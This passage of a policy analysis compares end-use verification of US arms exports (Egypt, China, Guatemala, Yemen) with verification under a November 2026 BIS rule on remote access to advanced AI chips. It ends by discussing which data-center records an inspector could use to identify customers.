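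Even then, GAO's auditors couldn't count a sample of them. US staff had sent Egypt the serial numbers in advance, but Egyptian officials took the auditors to a building full of devices that no longer needed annual counts. A US official thought the Egyptians may have misunderstood the request, since those devices had been in the strict tier until six months earlier.

Egypt kept all its Stingers at one site, while many of its night vision devices were reportedly with units in the field. Egypt had promised access to both, so the difference in access probably had more to do with where the equipment was than with the wording of the agreements.

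### Slow and partial answers

State made only 12 Blue Lantern checks in Egypt in those five years, all on government bodies. Exporters filed 1,280 applications for permanent exports to Egypt between October 2010 and April 2015, about a hundred for each check.

State asks embassies to finish a pre-license check within 30 days and a post-shipment check within 45. In Egypt these checks took about 105 and 191 days on average, and only two of the 12 finished on time. Egypt took more than eight months to answer questions about a shipment of thermal imagers. In a check on satellite components, the satellite was in space before State had enough information to close the case.

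Some of the delay came from the US side. The US embassy in Cairo sent many of its staff home from July to November 2013, after the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi. The four checks active in the second half of that year took more than twice as long, on average, as the other eight. In 2014 the embassy waited 52 days before contacting the Egyptian government about one request.

Many of the answers were incomplete when they did arrive:

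| Egypt's response | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 1 |
| Partial | 5 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

In one of the two cases without a response, the embassy never replied to Washington, so nobody knows whether it had asked Egypt anything.

State accepted some large gaps in Egypt's answers. It closed one pre-license check as favorable although Egypt hadn't said how it would secure a batch of night vision devices or which branch of the Interior Ministry would use them. It did the same for a shipment of riot-control items after Egypt ignored a question about how the ministry had used the items and what had happened to them. State officials told GAO that they didn't need every answer to make a licensing decision. But the missing answers mattered because State itself had linked some of the ministry's forces to human rights concerns.

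The officials also said that Egypt saw some questions as possible infringements of its sovereignty and had resisted site visits. The embassy staff who ran Blue Lantern from fiscal 2013 through 2015 made no site visits.

### Remedies in arms sales

The mildest remedy is to ask again. A senior US officer in Cairo asked Egyptian officials to open the night vision storage site, but they didn't. After GAO's report, State sent a team to Egypt in fall 2016 to explain Blue Lantern, its first such visit since 2008. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, which confirms that State made the trip but not that Egypt's answers improved.

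State can also hold up later licenses. It recommended against approving the exports in both Egyptian cases that got no response. This pressures a buyer who is still waiting for a license, which may be one reason Egypt answered pre-license questions faster, though it is hard to be sure with only four post-shipment checks to compare.

A more serious step is a report to Congress, which Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to make promptly on learning that a country may have committed a substantial violation of its duties on how weapons are used, transferred or secured. Refusing an inspection isn't one of those violations, but it can hide any of them. A government that refuses may therefore avoid a report, because US officials have no evidence of what is in its storeroom.

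The strongest remedy is to stop sales. A country becomes ineligible under section 3 if the President formally determines that it has committed a substantial violation, or if Congress does so by joint resolution. After making such a finding, the President can still let cash sales continue by certifying that ending them would significantly harm US security.

Reports to Congress can be classified, so outsiders can't count them reliably. But neither a President nor Congress appears to have made the formal finding that cuts off sales at any time since 1976. The best-known suspensions came about in other ways, and concerned the use of weapons rather than access for inspectors. Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in 1975, after Turkish forces used American weapons in Cyprus, and lifted it in 1978. The Reagan administration stopped shipping cluster munitions to Israel in 1982 because of how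 Israel had used them in Lebanon.

Allies rarely face these remedies because the United States wants other things from them. In Egypt's case, GAO lists fast passage for Navy ships through the Suez Canal, permission for military flights and help against terrorism. The United States suspended some aid in October 2013, partly over human rights abuses. In March 2015, five months after Egypt had turned inspectors away for the second time, it announced that it would resume the aid for reasons of national security.

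Congress had also made some fiscal 2015 aid conditional on progress toward democracy, but the Secretary of State waived those conditions in May 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2015). All US military aid to Egypt pays for American weapons and services, so US companies would also have lost business in a long suspension. For these reasons, the United States was unlikely to suspend aid over a locked storeroom.

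### China and the Unverified List

BIS depends just as heavily on the host government in China, where it can count on much less goodwill. In April 2004 the two countries' commerce ministries agreed on procedures for US visits to companies that had received controlled goods. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) presents the deal as a way to increase high-technology exports, so China had something to gain from it. That October, Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, said that inspectors had met no resistance and found no diversions (USINFO 2004).

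Even with the arrangement in place, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese companies in October 2007 from hosting foreign officials for export control checks without its approval. The two governments reached another agreement in January 2009, on visits to companies in the original Validated End-User program, but its terms are secret, according to GAO.

American lawmakers later complained that these arrangements gave BIS too little freedom. In December 2023, Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a critical review of BIS (*McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the review found that China allowed only one full-time export control officer in the country and that each end-use check needed Chinese consent. McCaul wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate the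 agreement or restrict exports further.

When BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on its public Unverified List. Exporters can still sell to a listed company, but they can't use license exceptions. If the goods need no license, the exporter must first get a written statement from the company. The Entity List is harsher. Exporters need a license for the goods specified in the company's entry, and BIS can review applications with a presumption of denial.

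On October 7, 2022, BIS set deadlines for host governments to allow end-use checks. A government has 60 days after BIS requests a check to make it possible. If it doesn't, BIS may add the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can start the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which requires a majority vote by a committee of several departments.

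BIS also added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine that it had verified. For parties already on the list, the 60-day wait before a possible move to the Entity List began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

The policy can punish a company for something its government did. BIS acknowledges this, and its rule allows it to list a company because of circumstances outside the company's control. The unfairness probably also makes the policy work, because it gives companies that want American goods a reason to press their government to let inspectors in.

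### What changed after October 2022

Access improved quickly. Axelrod told senators in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023) that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy. In the seven months after it, BIS completed more than 90 checks. Axelrod ran enforcement at BIS and had written the policy, so he had an interest in its success, but other records support his account.

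*Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023) reports that BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the list in December 2022 and another 27 in August 2023, after completing checks on them. It also reports that BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List. Companies could see that BIS was willing to carry out its threat to move unverified parties there, although Russia already faced heavy export restrictions.

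Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts the post-shipment checks that BIS recorded for China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Checks recorded | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million |

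The number of checks nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the new policy, then fell by about a quarter in fiscal 2024. The totals for earlier years seem to contradict Axelrod, but they include Hong Kong, where BIS has a separate officer, and some checks that BIS approved but never carried out.

The end of China's pandemic restrictions probably helped too, but BIS had completed the checks on the 26 companies by mid-December 2022, before China reopened its borders in January 2023. The timing suggests that the threat of listing was a major reason the checks took place.

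Better access didn't solve BIS's own problems. Of the 642 checks recorded over the five years, auditors found 99 still open, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had finished the paperwork. Half of these cases had been open for more than a year. In 13 of them, BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its internal watch list.

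BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. A supervisor partly blamed the case database, which can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS agreed to improve its oversight. It also responded to the audit by adding the parties to the watch list, opening investigative leads, or both.

### Inspections of chips in China in 2026

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives BIS a new reason to seek access. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed at a House hearing on July 14, 2026 that Chinese buyers had received a small number of them. He said the buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of the sale, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. This requirement goes further than the January 2026 rule, whose published conditions don't appear to include a right to visit.

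Kessler didn't say whether any inspections had taken place. According to McCaul's 2023 review, China had to approve each check. If that is still true, China can delay a visit that the buyer has already accepted.

The threat behind the 2022 policy may also have weakened. Lawmakers at the same hearing complained that the Entity List had stalled, according to the news site Legis1. FDD says the Commerce Department has reportedly refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese technology companies. If Chinese officials conclude that BIS won't add companies to the Entity List, they have less reason to meet the 60-day deadlines.

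### Objections from abroad

China's commerce ministry has accused the United States of using the Unverified List to damage international trade, according to TMTPost's *US Removes 27 Chinese Parties from Export-Restricted Unverified List*. China's response was friendlier when BIS removed the 27 companies from the list in August 2023. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the two sides could resolve specific concerns through communication based on "mutual respect", the state-run newspaper Global Times reported. This suggests that China objects less to the checks themselves than to Washington setting the terms alone.

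*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a more detailed case against inspections. It analyzes a draft BIS rule that news organizations described in early March 2026 and the US government withdrew about a week later. Under the reported draft, buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed US approval before anyone could apply for an export license. For projects above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in the American AI industry.

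The Fudan analysis argues against making end-use checks routine. It predicts that US officials would claim a right to enter foreign data centers, inspect the servers and read the operating logs. It says this would challenge the host's legal sovereignty and data security, and turn the data center into something like an American "enclave".

Its other main criticism is that disclosure would go only one way. Operators would have to reveal the data center's purpose, who rents its computing power and possibly the design of the AI models it runs. An operator that refused would be unlikely to get chips, but complying could make its customers lose trust in it. The analysis gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 of these chips.

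Some of this is speculation about a draft that never took effect, and a Chinese university has obvious reasons to warn other countries away from American terms. But the objections don't depend on Chinese interests. Egypt, a close US partner, was also sensitive about its sovereignty, and a cloud company anywhere would hesitate to show its customers' records to a foreign government. Reading logs is more objectionable than counting servers, since an inspector can verify a chip's identity without learning what the customer does with it.

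Other governments have accepted demanding terms to get chips. The United Arab Emirates agreed to US security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, according to the Fudan analysis. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### What the seller can withhold

No official report appears to compare the pressure the United States can put on weapons buyers and chip buyers, so the comparison here is an inference from how the two products work.

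An air force that buys F-16s needs spare parts, munitions, upgrades and training for decades, and the aircraft gradually become unusable without them. This gives Washington strong leverage over a country like Egypt, but Washington has been reluctant to use it.

A data center can keep running its accelerators for years without the manufacturer's help. It can repair some servers with parts from others, and its installed software will usually keep working. Losing fixes and support for new features is inconvenient but won't stop the chips. Losing access to the next generation of chips hurts more, because competitors can then do the same work faster and more cheaply.

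BIS therefore has the most leverage over a company that plans to keep expanding. It could also gain leverage over a host government that wants more data centers by slowing licenses for the whole country while a check is overdue. It can do this in Malaysia and Singapore now that its November 2026 rule requires licenses for many buyers there.

China has less reason to give way, because it is trying to replace American chips with its own. The Fudan analysis argues that a complete cutoff could speed up that effort. FDD, which wants tighter controls, sees H200 purchases as a stopgap while China makes the switch. Although they disagree about policy, both imply that threats to withhold chips will lose force as Chinese chips improve. Smuggling weakens the threat further, since a company that can get chips through Malaysia has less to fear from losing a license.

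The US government also has money at stake. According to FDD, it negotiated a 25 percent share of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China. Stopping those sales over a blocked inspection would reduce the government's income as well as Nvidia's.

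## Checking possession and checking use

A foreign army can account for every serial number and still use its American weapons in a way it promised not to. To find out how it used them, somebody has to see them being used or find evidence later. In 2022, GAO published two reports on how well US officials do this, one on Central America and one on the war in Yemen.

### Jeeps outside the embassy

On August 31, 2018, seven Jeeps with mounted weapons circled the US embassy in Guatemala City. The US Defense Department had given the Jeeps to a Guatemalan task force for fighting drug traffickers. Witnesses later saw them parked outside a United Nations-backed commission that investigated criminal groups inside the Guatemalan state. The commission was reportedly examining President Jimmy Morales's campaign finances, and he had announced that day that he wouldn't renew its mandate. US officials saw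 the patrol as intimidation. A Guatemalan official said the Jeeps were there to protect justice and security bodies.

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), which covers El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, found that US officials had reviewed at least five allegations about the task force's Jeeps. None involved Guatemala losing a Jeep or giving one away, so a perfect inventory would have found nothing wrong. US staff checked some of the Jeeps in fiscal 2021, including at the unit accused of the earlier misuse. Less than a month after that fiscal year ended, news reports alleged that Jeeps had been used to confront people protesting against a mining company. The Defense Department couldn't establish when or where the photographs were taken.

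The Jeeps are an imperfect test of Golden Sentry, because the Defense Department had supplied them under a counternarcotics law that didn't require monitoring. This also left nobody in charge of investigating. State said the case wasn't its responsibility because the Jeeps were outside Golden Sentry, and the Defense Department said its job was only to report allegations to State. A Defense Department policy review found repeated misuse, and in February 2019 the department stopped giving the task forces equipment and training, but it had no authority to take the Jeeps back.

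Coverage by Golden Sentry might not have helped much. Defense officials told GAO they would have responded the same way. They also said they designed the program to verify whether recipients still have equipment and protect it as required, not how they use it. That is hard to reconcile with the program's guidance, which lists checking use among its purposes, or with section 40A, which calls for "reasonable assurance" about use.

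In its written reply, the department argued that its staff are unlikely to see misuse because they don't watch recipients' operations, and that a third party is more likely to reveal it. It said it also relies on recipients' promises and on their interest in getting more weapons. This is a fair account of what an embassy can do, since no embassy has the staff to accompany every patrol. But relying on third parties works only if officials follow up on their reports.

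The State and Defense departments often did not investigate reported misuse. For example, neither investigated a 2018 newspaper report that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles. State officials told GAO it was unclear whether the rifles had come through a commercial sale, which Blue Lantern would cover, or a Defense Department program, which Golden Sentry would cover, so it was also unclear which program was responsible for the case.

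Routine monitoring sometimes shows equipment in use. Staff in the region completed one quarterly check by viewing a social media post of a donated airplane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly in an Independence Day celebration. Both uses were legitimate, but governments choose which uses to show publicly.

### Bombs in Yemen

The stakes were much higher in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had been fighting since 2015. According to GAO's *Yemen* (2022), the Defense Department administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to the two countries from fiscal 2015 through 2021. Most of it was weapons and services they bought through Foreign Military Sales, so the standard limits on use applied.

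Several reports found that the two countries' airstrikes and other attacks had caused extensive harm to civilians. Defense Department policy required staff to report any sign that a recipient had used American weapons against anything other than legitimate military targets. Yet the department hadn't reported any incidents of possible unauthorized use, and State couldn't show GAO that it had investigated any. State's comptroller disputed this conclusion and said State had provided documents on its oversight, but GAO said the documents didn't change its findings.

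The staff may have had no way to comply. WTOP (2022), a Washington news station, reported that officials at US Central Command told GAO "they do not know how" American staff in the two countries would get the necessary information. To judge an airstrike, an investigator needs to know which bomb hit which target and what the attackers knew when they chose it. Much of that information is in the files of the air force that carried out the strike. An American in Riyadh can count the bombs that remain, but the inventory will list the others only as used.

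### What the agencies have changed

The Central America report made five recommendations, and the agencies have carried out two. By June 2026 the Defense Department had updated its handbook to say that it will work with State to identify who should investigate alleged misuse of equipment not covered by Golden Sentry. It had also told the regional military commands to check the monitoring data at least quarterly, in response to errors in the lists. In El Salvador, staff had wrongly assumed that 268 of 303 sensitive items didn't need annual counts.

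GAO's most important recommendation is still open. GAO asked the Defense Department to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that recipients use equipment only for its intended purpose, and to plan how to fix any shortcomings. The department agreed in 2022. In December 2025, officials told GAO they were working with State to set up a study. In an update on the Yemen report, however, they mentioned a study of the monitoring program's scope that was completed in 2025 and might lead to changes. These may be separate studies. Neither update describes any change in what Golden Sentry checks.

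Only one of the four Yemen recommendations is closed. In August 2023 State issued a procedure for responding to reports that a foreign government had harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials analyze the incident, assess what it means for policy and plan a response. The Defense Department still hasn't satisfied GAO on guidance for its own staff. In February 2026 its officials said they were reviewing their civilian harm guidance, partly to see whether it fit the administration's priorities.

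The State Department's procedure gives officials steps to follow once a report arrives, but they still depend on journalists, aid groups and others for those reports.

### Why the gap is wider for chips

To misuse its Jeeps, Guatemala had to drive them through the capital, where anyone with a phone could photograph them. A company can rent AI chips to a forbidden customer without moving them, so the serial numbers, seals and ping times don't change. A data center can also give the same chips to a local university in the morning and a Chinese AI company in the afternoon, whereas an army would have to hand over its missiles for another country to use them.

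Rentals like Megaspeed's to Alibaba were generally legal because BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity wasn't subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS was stricter about ownership. Mondaq reports that in May 2026 BIS stated that shipments to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a license, even if the chips go to Singapore or Malaysia. But this guidance concerned who received the chips, so the old opinions still applied if a Singaporean company took delivery and rented them to the same Chinese company.

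### The rule of November 2026

BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. It requires a license to ship or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions. The rule doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export.

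The customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The data center can be anywhere. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban.

A license is needed above a threshold of 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard server version of Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

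990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At the price implied by Megaspeed's purchases, they would cost roughly $26 million. Newer chips have higher ratings, so fewer of them would reach the threshold.

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold depends on how many chips the customer can use at once, not on how long it uses them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year (about 6.1 million chip-hours) and stay below the threshold, but it would exceed it by renting 800 for one day (19,200 chip-hours).

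BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Two linked sites that each give a Chinese customer 400 H100s would together exceed the limit. The customer could presumably still rent 400 from each of two unconnected companies. Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model but would matter less for running many separate experiments.

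The rule also covers changes of use after delivery. Suppose a data center in Malaysia imports chips for local customers and takes on a large Chinese customer a year later. The chips haven't moved, but the operator now needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. In this respect the rule resembles the promise in a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which limits what a government may do with a weapon for as long as the government has it.

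Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters most to companies that need more American chips.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online store or videos on a social media site. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But they can run on the same accelerators as other AI systems, so to apply the exemption, someone has to check what the customer is doing as well as who the customer is.

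The rule's separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand applies regardless of who the data center's customers are, because BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Suppliers must file monthly reports on the exempt sales to companies with US headquarters, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

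### Objections to the rule

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, citing its authority under a 2018 export control law. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so most formal objections are probably still to come, but lawyers have already identified some likely disputes.

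The first concerns earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about their legal status. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing ones. Companies that relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions could reply that BIS had told them this business was outside its rules. Wiley Rein reads the new rule as substantially narrowing what those opinions allow, without entirely overturning them.

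Morrison Foerster also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power. Cloud companies often link their sites for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a service running when one building loses power. The firm suggests that cloud companies consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, which could make compliance easier. It would also give an inspector fewer machines to examine.

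Others object to who wrote the rule. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council did. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This matters in practice because BIS staff will have to interpret and enforce definitions that other agencies drafted.

### Evidence of who used the chips

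To apply the rule, an operator or inspector has to know who ultimately controls each customer and how much computing power the customer gets. If the customer claims the recommender exemption, the operator or inspector also has to know what the customer runs. A data center has more evidence on these points than an air base has about its bombs, because operators need records to schedule work and send bills. But most of that evidence belongs to the company under inspection.

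Customer identity records include registration papers, lists of owners and the results of background checks. Avellar recommends searching corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies, and considers this effective for screening buyers before export. These searches can't serve as continuous monitoring, because a customer can change owners the week after it passes. A visitor to the data center can confirm that the operator did the checks and kept the files, but somebody has to investigate the customer itself to find out whether it is a front company, much as an embassy does in a Blue Lantern case.

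Ownership matters even for small customers. If one Chinese parent company owned ten startups that each rented 100 H100s, each startup would be far below the threshold, but together they would have 1,000 chips. An operator that looked at each account separately would miss the connection.

A contract shows what the customer and operator agreed, including the number of chips, the rental period and whether the customer may resell access. If a Chinese-owned company signs up for 1,000 H100s at one site, the contract alone is good evidence that the operator needs a license. A clause that limits the customer to recommender systems is much weaker evidence of how the chips will be used, because it records a promise. Avellar suggests comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, which would expose a furniture importer that claimed to need thousands of accelerators. The comparison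 wouldn't show what Alibaba uses its chips for, because Alibaba runs online stores and also develops advanced AI models.

Billing records show who paid and for how much computing time. They are harder to falsify than contracts because a bank usually has its own record of the payment. An auditor can also compare them with the building's capacity. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the bills account for only 6 million, the other 1.2 million equal about 1,670 chips running all month, more than twice the threshold. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as repairs, idle machines or its own research. The auditor could use power readings to check a claim that the chips were idle.

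Workload records come closest to showing use. The software that assigns jobs to servers typically logs which account ran each job, on which machines and for how long. These logs can show that one account had 800 chips at once, which a monthly bill might not. But an operator that controls the logs can edit them. Some customers also rent whole servers and install their own software, so the operator knows who has the machines but may have no record of what runs on them.

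Instruments can measure how much power a group of servers uses and how much data moves between them, without relying on the operator's paperwork. When hundreds of chips train one model, they tend to work in step and exchange data constantly, whereas the load on chips that answer users' questions rises and falls with demand. An inspector could use these patterns to question a false account of the work. However, the inspector couldn't identify the customer from them, and might not be able to tell an exempt recommender system from a forbidden model, because recommender systems also have to be trained.

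A user's login location is also poor evidence, because the rule depends on where the company has its headquarters. A Chinese company's engineers in Singapore count toward the threshold, and an American company's engineers in Shanghai don't. A customer that wants to hide a Chinese connection can route its traffic through another country anyway.

### What a site visit could confirm

An inspector learns more by comparing these records than by reading each one separately. The inspector could choose several racks at random, ask which customers are currently using them, and then request the contracts, recent bills and job logs for those machines. The chips' serial numbers would tie the records to the hardware. If the logs list a Malaysian bank as the user of a rack but the bank has no contract for it, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy.

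This test can reveal false records, but it covers only the chosen racks and the period for which the operator kept logs. A forbidden customer could also stay off the machines on the day of an announced visit. If BIS required operators to send usage totals regularly, an inspector could compare the logs on site with figures submitted months earlier, before the operator knew which racks the inspector would choose. BIS could model these reports on the six-monthly ones for Data Center Validated End-User status and make them a condition of licenses under the new rule.

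Even accurate records may identify only the operator's direct customer. The rule covers indirect access, so an operator may need a license if it rents chips to a Singaporean cloud company that then rents them to a Chinese company. The Chinese company's name would appear only in the cloud company's records, which the inspector had not planned to check.
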